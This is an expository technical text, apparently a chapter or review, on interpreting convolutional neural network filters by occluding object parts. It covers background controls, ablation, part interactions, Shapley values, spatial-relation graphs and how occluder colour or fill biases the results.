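One remedy is to add up the differences over all the photographs and divide by the sum of the intact responses. This gives 17.3/30.5, or 57%, and the fourth photograph barely affects it. Another is to leave out photographs where the intact response is below some minimum. Either is reasonable, but both make it easy to overlook that the filter mostly ignored the dog's head in the fourth photograph. When the filter is active, it depends strongly on the head, and it was active in three of the four photographs with a head. The label "head" suggests both that the filter depends on the head and that it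 is active when a head is present, so each should be reported with its own number.

Scores are also less reliable for parts that are often out of view. If only 20 of 100 photographs show the dog's legs, the leg score is averaged over those 20, so it will be noisier than the head score. Those 20 may also be unrepresentative, with more dogs seen from a distance and fewer close-ups.

### How the ranking changes

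Real parts differ in size, so each needs a background control of the same size. Suppose the head occupies 2,000 pixels of a photograph and the torso 8,000, and another filter's response falls from 10 to 6 with the head covered and to 4 with the torso covered. The raw drops of 40% and 60% would make this a torso filter. Now suppose covering 2,000 pixels of background lowers the response from 10 to 9, and covering 8,000 lowers it to 5. The head's score is then (9 − 6)/10, or 30%, and the torso's is (5 − 4)/10, or 10%, so the order reverses.

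Dividing each drop by the area of the part would be a simpler correction, but it favours tiny parts because responses aren't proportional to the covered area. The head would score 2 percentage points per 100 pixels and the torso 0.75, while a 100-pixel eye that lowers the response by only 5% would score 5. Matched controls avoid this problem, although a close-up of a dog may not have 8,000 pixels of background to cover.

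The choice between absolute and relative drops affects how filters compare. Filter A in the next table is the one from the first example, and the other two are also invented. The last column divides the absolute score by the standard deviation of the filter's response across a varied set of photographs. The assumed standard deviations are 2, 40 and 1.

| Filter | Intact | Head covered | Background covered | Absolute score | Relative score | Score in standard deviations |
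|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 65% | 3.3 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 95 | 25 | 25% | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.8 |

A different filter scores highest in each column. Filter B has the largest absolute score mainly because all its responses are large. That alone doesn't make it important, since the next layer can give it small weights. Filter C loses most of its response when the head disappears, but that response was already very small, and it varies by more than the amount lost from one photograph to the next. The last column is probably the most useful for finding head filters, because a high value means that the head makes an unusually large difference to that filter. Estimating the standard deviations for this column requires a separate set of photographs, and the result depends on what is in them.

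The number of "head filters" depends on the threshold too. With a minimum relative score of 50%, A and C qualify. At 70% only C does, and at 20% all three do. The definition of the score gives no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs. Computing the score with a second background patch in place of the head would make the choice less arbitrary, because any score above zero would then come from where the patch happens to be placed. If 99% of filters score below 12% in this comparison, 12% is a defensible minimum for real parts, though around 5 filters in a layer of 512 would still pass by chance.

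A filter shouldn't be labelled "head" just because its score for the head passes the minimum. A filter that scores 65% for the head, 60% for the torso and 55% for the legs depends on most of the dog. In the first example, the head scores 70 points higher than the next part, and this gap supports the label as much as the 65% does.

### Wheels and cat faces

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, covered named parts of ImageNet photographs with black blocks and recorded which filters in a modified VGG-16 switched off. Covering the wheels of a car switched off filters 131, 410 and 474 in the twelfth convolutional layer. Filter 410 also switched off when the block covered the wheels of a bike or a motorcycle. In photographs of cats, filter 385 in the eleventh layer switched off when the block covered the eyes, the nose or the mouth, while in the twelfth layer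 filter 76 reacted only to the mouth and filter 205 only to the nose.

Li and colleagues modified the network by adding a small module to every convolutional layer except the first and last. The module averages each feature map entering the layer, passes the averages through two small layers of its own, and chooses which filters to use before the network runs them. A "switched off" filter is therefore one the module didn't select. Selection doesn't directly measure the filter's response, although the training encourages the two to agree.

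Training also rewards the modules for choosing filters in a way that reveals the image's class, which allows another explanation for the wheel result. A car without visible wheels may look less like a car, so a module may drop filters it normally selects for cars, whether or not they respond to wheels. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. For each picture, they show the three filters whose active regions overlap most with the covered part, so these filters were at least active in the right place. But because they show only these three, we can't tell how many others switched off, perhaps far from the wheels.

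Li and colleagues don't describe covering an equal area of road or sky. The cat photographs partly make up for this, because the parts of the face serve as controls for one another. Filter 76 switched off when a block covered the mouth but not when one covered the nose a short distance away, so a black block on the face isn't enough to explain the change. Filter 385 has no such control. Li and colleagues conclude that it detects the entire face, which may be right, but a filter disturbed by any black block on a cat would give the same result. Placing a block over the cat's back would help to separate the two explanations.

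Filter 410 is the most convincing of the wheel filters because its label holds for both cars and bikes. The two have little in common around the wheel, so the label is less likely to depend on the bodywork. Li and colleagues attribute the filter's behaviour to the texture and shape of wheels, which are similar across vehicles.

Recording only whether a filter is on or off misses partial drops in its response. In the last convolutional layer of the modified VGG-16, 60 filters were on for all 50,000 validation images. If covering a wheel halved the response of one of these filters, the record would most likely show no change. The problem would be worse in ordinary networks, because the clear switching between on and off comes largely from the extra training objectives. When Li and colleagues added the modules to a 56-layer network without those objectives, only 0.3% of its filters were on for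 some images and off for others, compared with 30% when they trained it with all the objectives. In an ordinary CNN, the score therefore has to measure how far the response falls.

Their results also suggest that "wheel" can be too coarse a label. Filters 131, 410 and 474 were active on different areas of the car's wheel. In a separate test on an 18-layer network, Li and colleagues merged the active regions of all the filters that switched off when a feature was covered. The merged region matched the feature's outline about three times as well as the best single filter did. A part score would give all three car filters the same label unless the experimenter also covered smaller regions of the wheel, such as the rim and the tyre.

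### The work of marking parts

Asking people to describe filters, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes more work as the network grows. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) makes this objection and proposes an automated measure for large networks. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for example, asked each annotator 4,096 questions to examine 256 filters for 16 object classes. For each pair of filter and class, they showed annotators the ten strongest activations and asked whether the highlighted areas systematically covered the same concept. Two annotators agreed on the type of filter in 79% of cases.

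With named parts, the manual work depends on the number of photographs and parts instead of the number of filters. Marking 3 parts in 100 photographs for each of 16 classes takes 4,800 boxes, and a program can place the background patches given the object's rough location. For a single layer of 256 filters, marking parts takes no fewer steps than answering 4,096 questions, though drawing a box around a head is easier than judging what ten pictures have in common. For all 4,224 convolutional filters in VGG-16, the same 4,800 boxes would replace 67,584 questions. The computation is modest at seven passes per photograph (one intact, three with parts covered, three with controls), or 11,200 in all.

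Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked an open-ended question, which has the clear advantage that annotators can give answers nobody expected. With a fixed list of parts, they can answer "collar" only if it is on the list. Running the sliding patch on a few photographs first, and adding whatever it reveals to the list, would recover some of this advantage.

Boxes are quick to draw but imprecise. If a head is roughly circular, a square that just encloses it is about 21% background, and a box around a dog's legs includes a lot of the ground between them. Tracing the outline of every part avoids this but takes much more work. It also introduces a different error, because a filter can still respond to the outline of a grey patch in the exact shape of a dog's head.

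Other people have already traced the parts of common subjects. BRODEN, which Li and colleagues used to score their filters, has more than 60,000 images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, including parts of objects, and some of these annotations mark individual pixels. Li and colleagues used its outlines without occluding anything. They enlarged a filter's feature map, kept the strongest area, and divided its overlap with the outline by the total area covered by either. They counted a filter as matching a concept in an image if this ratio exceeded 0.01. This threshold is very low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each would pass if they shared 20 pixels. Even a stricter threshold wouldn't show what causes the response, so the outlines would be more informative as masks for occlusion.

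A specialist collection, such as photographs of one company's machines, is less likely to come with outlines. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel of an image to an object or part, could draw them automatically, so a person would only need to check a sample. How much this helps depends on the model's mistakes. If it misses the head entirely in a random fifth of the photographs and covers an irrelevant area instead, a true score of 65% falls to about 52%, and a good filter might fall below the threshold. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the model always counted the collar as part of the head, a collar filter would get a high head score, and more photographs would only make the wrong label look more certain.

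### Starting from the filters

A companion paper by largely the same team appears directly before Hong and Wang's in the proceedings *Data Science* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2021). Its method works in the opposite direction, starting with the filters in the network's high layers. It selects those that are important for a given class, using their activation values, their frequencies and their contribution to the classification. It then produces deconvolution images for these filters, the kind that Zeiler and Fergus checked with their grey square, and a person labels each filter by comparing the highlighted region with the original photograph. The team checked the labels against sets of feature images from experts.

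This method can discover a collar filter because nobody has to list the parts first. It also checks whether the filter contributes to the classification, which a part score does not measure.

Its labels rest on weaker evidence, though, because nobody covers the highlighted region to see whether the response falls. Selecting filters for high activation and high frequency also favours those that respond to whatever is common in the photographs. If most of the dogs are standing on grass, a grass filter will do well on both measures. A careful annotator would label it "grass", but it could easily be mislabelled "legs" if the highlighted region runs along the dog's legs. Covering the legs and then an equal area of grass would expose the mistake.

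The companion paper also reports that the same important filters keep consistent meanings across similar categories, much as filter 410 reacted to wheels on three types of vehicle. This consistency is good evidence that a label does not fit one class merely by coincidence. It is less useful for ruling out a mistake that the classes share, such as one caused by the background, because photographs of similar animals tend to have similar backgrounds.

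*Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept* also starts from the filters, but uses occlusion to choose them. It learns a single occluding pattern for a whole class of images, designed to disrupt the filters that class depends on until the network's predictions change. It scores each filter by how much its activation changes, combines the filters according to their scores into one detector for the class, and tests the detector's meaning.

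The paper acknowledges that learning such a pattern amounts to attacking the network. This makes the response drops harder to interpret than those from a plain patch over a head. A pattern trained to suppress a filter can lower its response while the head remains partly visible, so a large drop shows that the filter is vulnerable to the pattern but doesn't identify the part that normally activates it. The scores are better suited to choosing which filters to examine. A patch over each named part, with its matching control, can then test what those filters respond to.

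## Combining part responses into a configuration

Hong and Wang's procedure ends by identifying the filters that recognise each specified feature of a class. These results can be arranged in a table with a row for each filter and a column for each part. The part scores only describe what the filters respond to, so the table may not show how the network recognises the class. For example, a network may have filters for heads, torsos and legs but not use them to recognise dogs.

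### Which filters affect the class

Here is an invented table for the class "dog". Each part score is a relative drop minus the background drop, and the last column gives the accuracy lost on photographs of dogs when the experimenter sets the filter's output to zero.

| Filter | Head | Torso | Legs | Accuracy lost on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | −5% | −10% | 12 points |
| 2 | 70% | 5% | 0% | 0 points |
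| 3 | 5% | 0% | 55% | 3 points |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 9 points |

Filter 2 has the highest head score, but removing it does not change accuracy on dogs. Removing filter 4 lowers accuracy substantially, three times as much as removing the leg filter. Filter 4 matches none of the listed parts, so perhaps it responds to fur. "A head and, less importantly, legs" would be a fair summary of filters 1 and 3, but it omits filter 4.

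Multiplying the part score by the accuracy loss gives one number for each filter and part, such as 7.8 for filter 1 and the head. This number is good enough for choosing which filters to examine, but it can be misleading because the later layers may not use filter 1's response to the head.

A more direct experiment swaps one feature map between two runs. Run the network with the head covered and save filter 1's feature map. Then run it on the intact photograph, replace filter 1's map with the saved one, and let the later layers finish. The rest of the layer behaves as if the head were visible, so any fall in the "dog" score comes from the head's effect on filter 1. Writing $x_p$ for the photograph with part $p$ covered and $f_c$ for the class score, the effect of the part through filter $k$ is

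$$M_k(p,c) = f_c(x) - f_c\big(x;\, A_k \leftarrow A_k(x_p)\big).$$

If covering the head lowers the "dog" score by 40 points and the swap lowers it by 6, filter 1 on its own accounts for only a small share of the head's effect. The swap needs a separate run of the later layers for every filter and part, or 1,536 partial runs per photograph for 512 filters and three parts, so it makes sense to use it only on filters that already have a high part score.

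*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* gives a good example of a filter's label matching the effect of removing it. The network is AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The images that most strongly activate one filter in its last convolutional layer show beds. Removing this filter lowered accuracy over all classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy by 50 points on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. The labels come from the images that activate each filter most, and no parts of those images were occluded, so the "bed" filter might depend on pillows.

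A zero in the last column doesn't prove that the network ignores the filter. If filters 1 and 2 both respond to heads, either may stand in for the other. The same paper therefore also removes filters in groups, adding at each step the filter whose removal does the most further damage to the class. Removing five filters this way lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing filters at random had almost no effect. This search can still miss two filters that replace each other perfectly, because removing either first does no damage.

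Bau and colleagues also reversed their ski resort experiment, keeping the 20 most important filters and removing the other 492 in the layer. Accuracy at identifying ski resorts was still 77.7%, only 3.7 points below that of the intact network. Results were similar across all 365 scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important filters reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. A small set of filters in that layer can therefore be nearly sufficient for deciding whether an image belongs to one class, but those filters are of little use for other classifications. With only the 20 ski resort filters left, accuracy over all the scenes was 2.1%.

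Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that best match named concepts tend to be important to many classes, while filters that matter to one class or none match less well. A table of nameable parts will therefore over-represent what classes share, which makes it less useful for finding what distinguishes one class from its neighbours.

### The same part in different photographs

Averaging part scores over photographs makes most sense if covering a dog's left eye changes the network's response in much the same way for different dogs. Zeiler and Fergus tested this in the 2013 preprint of their paper but left the analysis out of the 2014 conference version.

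They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph $i$ and layer $l$, they subtracted the features of the covered photograph from those of the intact one, giving a vector of changes $\epsilon_i^l$. They kept only the sign of each change and counted the disagreements between every pair of photographs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big),$$

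where $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ. A low score means that covering the part changed the same features in the same direction. Their results, as mean values, were:

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
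| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the last convolutional layer, covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering random parts of the dog. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes some correspondence between the same parts of different dogs, although nobody designed it to. At layer 7 the difference almost disappeared. They suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

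The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Layer 5 features have positions, and in five frontal portraits the left eyes probably fall in similar places, while the random patches fall in different ones. Covering similar places would change similar positions in the feature maps even if the network didn't represent eyes. Layer 7 is fully connected and its features have no positions, so this would also explain why the difference fades there. Covering the same arbitrary spot on the cheek in all five photographs would have been a better control.

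The measure also ignores the size of a change, so a fall from 10 to 9.9 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 0. Features that stay at zero in both photographs count as agreeing, which probably keeps all the scores low. The evidence for averaging over photographs is encouraging but limited, because it comes from five dogs and the error ranges for the nose overlap.

### Parts that matter only in combination

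As the face with two eyes showed, covering one part at a time can be a poor guide to what a filter depends on. The remedy is to cover two parts separately and then together. With $x_{pq}$ for the photograph with both $p$ and $q$ covered, the interaction between the parts is

$$I_k(p,q) = a_k(x) - a_k(x_p) - a_k(x_q) + a_k(x_{pq}).$$

This equals the drop from covering $p$ while $q$ is visible, minus the drop from covering $p$ while $q$ is hidden. It is zero if the presence of one part makes no difference to the contribution of the other. Take three invented filters and a photograph of a car from the side:

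| Filter | Intact | Front wheel covered | Rear wheel covered | Both covered | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both wheels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts either wheel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Adds the wheels | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The filter that requires both wheels loses its whole response when either one is covered. Its two drops add up to 200%, so part scores can't be shares of a response. The filter that responds to either wheel depends on wheels just as completely, but covering only one causes no drop, so any screening that covers one part at a time will miss it. Single occlusions reliably describe only the additive filter. For that filter, the front wheel contributes 4, the rear wheel 3, and the remaining 3 comes from elsewhere.

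Some interactions come from how the experimenter summarises the feature map. Suppose a plain wheel filter gives a 10 at each of two wheels and zeros elsewhere. With both wheels visible, then each occluded in turn, then both occluded, its maximum is 10, 10, 10, 0, the same pattern as a filter that accepts either wheel. Its sum is 20, 10, 10, 0, so the interaction is zero. Computing both summaries takes no extra runs, and an interaction that appears only in the maximum may just mean that the photograph contains two of the same thing.

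The ReLU can also produce an interaction. Suppose the front wheel adds 8 to a filter's weighted sum, the rear wheel adds 7 and the bias subtracts 5. The sum is then 10 with both wheels visible, 3 with only the front wheel, 2 with only the rear wheel and −5 with neither, so the interaction is zero. The ReLU turns the −5 into 0, which makes the interaction 5. This interaction is real, since the later layers receive the values after the ReLU, but it reflects a threshold more than a sensitivity to pairs of wheels.

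Each of $n$ parts can be visible or covered, so testing every combination takes $2^n$ runs, or 16 for four parts, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Covering only single parts and pairs takes far fewer runs, 56 for ten parts including the intact photograph, but it can miss some configurations. For example, a filter that responds fully to any one of a dog's four legs keeps its maximum until all four are covered, so covering one or two legs doesn't lower its response. Treating the legs as one part solves this problem, but only if the experimenter thinks to group them.

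Shapley values avoid the need to guess which parts belong together. Imagine uncovering the parts one by one in a random order and noting how much the response rises when a given part appears. The part's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_k(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a_k(x) - a_k(x_p)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a_k(x_q) - a_k(x_{pq})\big].$$

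For the filter that accepts either wheel, each wheel gets a Shapley value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the wheels no longer look irrelevant. But each wheel also gets 5 for the filter that needs both. Shapley values show which parts matter but not how they combine, so it's worth reporting the interaction next to them. They also take many runs to compute, so experimenters usually sample some of the orders. Sampling 100 orders takes about 2,000 runs for twenty parts. For ten parts, it takes about 1,000, almost as many as testing all 1,024 combinations.

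### Removing parts until the class is lost

Zhou and colleagues used a method that takes less computation to find a set of parts that is enough for the network to classify an image correctly. They divided a photograph that Places-CNN classified correctly into segments, then repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score the least, until the network misclassified the image. The segments left just before the error are roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. For 20 segments, this takes at most 210 runs of the network.

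Their first version used automatic segmentation. For the second, they used the SUN database's object outlines, which made it possible to count what survived:

| Scene | Objects that survived, with the share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

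These lists come close to semantic configurations, if a configuration is a set of parts and a scene's parts are its objects. Size alone doesn't explain why the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, because walls are also large and remained in only 28%.

The procedure handles substitutes better than single occlusion does. If a bedroom has two lamps and the network needs only one, the procedure removes the first lamp early because doing so doesn't lower the score. The second lamp then becomes essential and stays. But a tiny difference in score may determine which lamp survives. An object with a substitute therefore survives less often than its importance warrants, which may well affect overlapping labels such as "paintings" and "pictures".

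An object with a low percentage may still affect the network's output. Walls might add a lot to the score of an ordinary bedroom image, yet be unnecessary when the bed is visible. Which objects remain also depends on the competing classes. A bed may be enough to separate bedrooms from the 204 other scene categories in Places-CNN, but a network that also had to recognise hospital wards would probably need more than the bed.

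Zhou and colleagues measured the class score, so their finding that the bed remained doesn't show which filters respond to it. The bed filter in the AlexNet trained on 365 places is an obvious candidate for the same role. But removing it lowered performance on bedrooms by only 15 points, which suggests that other filters also respond to beds or that the rest of the room can often compensate.

Wu, Su and colleagues, in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, start from the same difficulty on the side of the filters. Disabling the network's units one at a time ignores how they work together, and trying every combination costs too much. Their answer, the single occluding pattern for a whole class described earlier, is the smallest change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the network abandon the correct class on all the training photographs at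 once. The score of unit $j$ (one value in a layer) is its average response drop over the $N$ photographs of the class:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_j(x_i) - a_j(x_i - \delta)\big).$$

Wu and colleagues weight each filter by the sum of these scores over its feature map. To change the network's answer, the pattern has to counteract filters that could replace one another, so backup filters that seem useless when removed one at a time can still score high. However, a single score per filter, taken from one joint change, can't show which filters back each other up. They also set negative scores to zero, which discards filters that respond to the absence of something.

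They learned patterns for 100 ImageNet classes. In ResNet-50, the patterns lowered average accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%, and two other networks gave similar results. To test the scores, they used them to weight the filters, then trained small networks to recognise each class from the weighted feature maps alone. These small networks reached 94.7% to 98.3% accuracy, depending on the original network, compared with 83.8% to 89.0% when the weights came from gradients.

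Much of that advantage depends on Wu and colleagues' requirement that each pattern keep working after the photographs have been slightly rotated and mixed with noise. Without it, the figure for ResNet-50 was 89.2%, barely above the 89.0% from gradients. Unconstrained patterns seem to disturb mostly fragile filters, and the requirement seems to steer them towards the filters that matter to the class.

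Wu and colleagues cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts, and ranked the concepts with the help of their filter scores to identify what a class depends on. Adding the top five concepts to a blank image recovered over 74% of the network's original accuracy, and deleting the top five from full photographs removed over 45% of it. If a few segments are nearly enough, and the network often still recognizes a photograph without its most important segments, then the class has more than one sufficient set of parts, which a single list can't represent.

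### Testing whether arrangement matters

Even a complete table of responses to all $2^n$ combinations would not show whether a filter depends on how the parts are arranged. Covering a dog's head removes both the head and its spatial relations to the rest of the dog. One filter might need a head and a neck anywhere in view, while another needs the head on top of the neck. Both could give 10 for the intact photograph and 0 whenever either part is covered. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to keep both parts visible and move one.

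*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses the term configural processing, from research on human vision, for any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how an object is represented. It is usually contrasted with texture processing, because gravel still looks like gravel after its stones are rearranged. According to the paper, most earlier tests of whether models are sensitive to arrangement used synthetic images or trained the model further for the test. Such tests show that a type of network can learn arrangement, but not that an ordinary classifier has learned it, which is what matters for interpreting its filters.

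For an existing network, the simplest test is to swap the dog's head with a piece of lawn of the same shape. All the parts are still in the picture, but the head now lies on the grass. If a filter's response stays about the same, the filter probably doesn't depend on where the head is. A drop in the response is harder to interpret, because the swap also creates seams around both pieces and puts the head against a new background.

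Shuffling has the same problem on a larger scale. It cuts the whole photograph into square tiles and rearranges them at random, so no parts need to be outlined. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a control for the seams. It copies the strips along the tile boundaries of the shuffled image, one pixel on either side, onto the original photograph. The result has the grid lines of a shuffled image with everything still in its place. The strips interrupt some contours slightly, so the control overstates the effect of the seams alone. The paper attributes most of the classifier's performance loss to the disruption of local structure. The same control should work for a single swapped head, by copying the strip along its outline.

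Shuffling tiles has a serious weakness as a test of arrangement because it can also break up the parts themselves. If a photograph 224 pixels wide is cut into a 4 by 4 grid, each tile is 56 pixels wide, and a head 50 pixels wide fits inside a single tile in only about 3% of its possible positions. In the rest, shuffling cuts the head into pieces, so even a filter that responds to heads regardless of arrangement will respond less. Moving whole, outlined parts takes more work, but it changes the arrangement while keeping each part intact.

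The result also depends on which response the experimenter records. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a value in the fifth layer can depend only on a square of the image 139 pixels wide. If a dog is 200 pixels long, no fifth-layer value can depend on both the tip of its nose and the tip of its tail. Filters at that depth may represent small arrangements, such as eyes above a nose, but larger ones can be represented only in the fully connected layers, which receive every position of every feature map. So the move could sharply lower the "dog" score while barely changing a filter's response, which would mean that the arrangement matters to the class but not to this filter.

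### Modelling the spatial relations directly

Moving a part tests one relation at a time, and someone has to choose that relation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, look for relations automatically, using the positions where filters respond. One filter's feature map may have several peaks, such as one on a horse's head and another on its neck. The method tries to separate these peaks into part patterns, which become the nodes of a graph. Each edge connects a pattern to one in the next layer up that tends to appear with it at a stable distance and direction.

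The method learns from the top layer down and doesn't need anyone to mark parts. For every filter, it sets up a fixed number of nodes, 20 or 40 in VGG-16, and gives each a random starting position. It then assigns the peaks in the training photographs to nodes, moves each node's expected position to fit its peaks better, and connects the node to the 15 upper patterns that best predict where it appears. It repeats these steps 20 times for each layer. Peaks that fit no pattern, such as those caused by background noise, are assigned to a spare node.

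If $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the learned positions of a pattern $V$ and an upper pattern $V'$, and the upper pattern appears at $\mathbf{p}_{V'}$ in a new photograph, the model expects $V$ nearby according to

$$P(\mathbf{p} \mid \mathbf{p}_{V'}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{p};\; \mathbf{p}_{V'} + \mu_V - \mu_{V'},\; \sigma_{V'}^2\big).$$

This is a bell curve centred on the usual displacement. Suppose a horse's ear normally appears 30 pixels above its face, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. If the face pattern is at row 120, the ear should be near row 90. If the ear's filter has a peak of 8 at row 92 and a peak of 10 at row 150, the model multiplies each peak by the curve's height at that row. With the curve scaled to a maximum of 1, the results are about 8.0 and 0.1, so the model picks the weaker peak as the ear, whereas taking the filter's maximum would have picked the peak at row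 150.

To check whether a node follows the same part from photograph to photograph, Zhang and colleagues measured its distance from the marked head, back and tail of birds. They computed how much these distances varied, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. For VGG-16, the variation was 0.064 for the nodes and 0.140 for the strongest peaks of raw filters. On an image 224 pixels square, these are about 20 and 44 pixels. The distances also varied less for the nodes in the other three networks tested.

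The comparison favours the nodes, though, because the model uses expected positions to locate them. The photographs were also cropped to the bird, so even a detector that always chose the middle of the crop would have fairly stable distances to the head and tail. In a separate, more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues used the nodes to find named parts in new photographs with only a few labelled examples. On the bird collection, the average normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best competing method. On a second collection, the nodes had the lowest error for five of six animals, all except cows.

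So the graph captures real regularities in where parts are, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them. Ears are above faces in nearly every photograph of a horse, so a network with one filter for ears and another for faces would produce a stable displacement between the two even if no later layer used it. The graph is better treated as a source of hypotheses about arrangement. If it connects ears to faces, the experimenter can move the ears 60 pixels to the side, three standard deviations in the example above, and see whether the "horse" score falls by more than it does with the seams alone.

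## How the choice of occluder changes the result

A grey square over a dog's head hides the head, but it also adds its own edges, flat interior and colour to the photograph. The drop in the filter's response therefore comes from both the missing head and these additions.

Suppose that the two effects simply add up. If losing the part takes $L$ away from a filter's response and the occluder adds $E$, the response drop is

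$$D = L - E,$$

where $E$ is negative if the occluder suppresses the filter. Here are three invented filters, each with a response of 10 to the intact photograph:

| Filter | Lost with the head | Added by the patch | Response with head covered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 | −30% |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 40% |

Filter 1 gets more than half of its response from the head, but a first screening would probably discard it. Filter 3 doesn't use the head at all but could be mistaken for a head filter. Filter 2's response rises when the head is covered, even though the head was contributing to it. A response also rises when the covered part had been suppressing the filter, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the head was contributing or suppressing.

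Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that a patch can activate filters inside a network. They masked a central square of a dog photograph in ResNet-50, setting the masked values to zero at every layer. After the first block of layers, the top edge of the square appeared as a line of high activation. They suspect that the sudden step from image to zeros triggers edge-sensitive filters. This example uses only one photograph, and zeroing the masked values at every layer is a more severe change than placing a patch on the image alone, but they also report edge artefacts with an ordinary grey patch.

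The edge a patch creates is stronger when the patch differs more in brightness from its surroundings. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a grey patch of 120 over the eye of a black dog might border fur of 30, a difference of 90. On a lawn of 130, the same patch differs by only 10, so subtracting the equal-area background control would remove too little of the edge's effect. For a grey dog in the snow, it would remove too much. Placing the control where the contrast is similar helps, if the photograph has such a place.

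### Six fills

| Fill | What can remain of the part | What the fill adds | How unfamiliar the image becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (average colour of the training images) | Outline | Flat area, edges | Moderately, less if training included grey patches |
| Black | Outline, colour of dark parts | Flat area, often stronger edges | Usually more than with grey |
| Mean colour of the covered region | Outline, overall colour | Flat area, often weaker edges | Varies with how much texture is lost |
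| Blur | Outline, colour, coarse shape | Unnaturally smooth area | Often mildly, since real photographs have blurred areas |
| Noise | Outline | Fine texture, with tiny edges throughout | Strongly |
| Generated background | Sometimes the whole part, redrawn | Invented grass, fur or objects | Least when the fill is convincing |

Setting a region to zero can make it either grey or black. Classifiers usually subtract the training set's average colour from a photograph before processing it, so zero means black before that step and grey after it. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses zero to mean grey, while *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses it to mean black.

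Neither colour is neutral. Where a first-layer filter lies wholly inside a flat patch, its output is

$$\max\Big(0,\; c\sum_j w_j + \beta\Big),$$

with $c$ for the patch's colour value (taking a single colour channel for simplicity), $w_j$ for the weights and $\beta$ for the bias. Grey makes $c$ zero and leaves only the bias. In the usual scaling, black is about −2, so a filter with weights that sum to −3 and a bias of 0.1 gives 0.1 on grey and 6.1 on black. Even grey doesn't stay blank for long, because later layers add their own biases and bring in values from outside the patch. Balasubramanian and Feizi found non-zero values throughout a greyed-out region after a few layers.

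A black occluder also leaves dark areas dark. Li and colleagues covered car wheels with black blocks. Because tyres are already black, the three filters that stopped activating must have been responding to more than a dark area.

To compare fills, Agarwal and Nguyen filled the exact outline of the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether a standard classifier, Inception-v3, still gave the right class. It was right for 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with noise. Random guessing among the network's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

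They take lower accuracy as a sign that the fill removed more of the bird. That makes sense for blur, which visibly leaves much of the bird in place. Even when they blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was 0.32. A small drop under blur therefore doesn't rule out that a filter depends on the part, because the filter may use the part's colour or rough shape.

The low figure for noise is harder to interpret. A pond is some evidence for a duck, so the surroundings alone may justify the 8.9% that remained with a generated background. Noise left half of that, perhaps because it also disrupted the network's use of the pond. So the fill that lowers accuracy most isn't necessarily the one that removes a part most cleanly. *IBO* (2024) describes a variant of noise for tissue images that draws each pixel from the image's own range of values. This preserves the overall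 mix of colours but still scrambles their arrangement.

The colour of the occluder also affects CNNs differently from people. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered half of the object in each of 80 photographs with evenly spaced lines that were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the scene. People judged whether the object matched one in a second photograph, and were right 87.4% of the time with black lines and 85.5% with scene colours. The older CNN designs they tested, such as ResNet and VGG, had to name the object, and did worst with black lines and best with scene colours. The occluder that looks least obtrusive to the experimenter may therefore not be the one that disturbs the network least.

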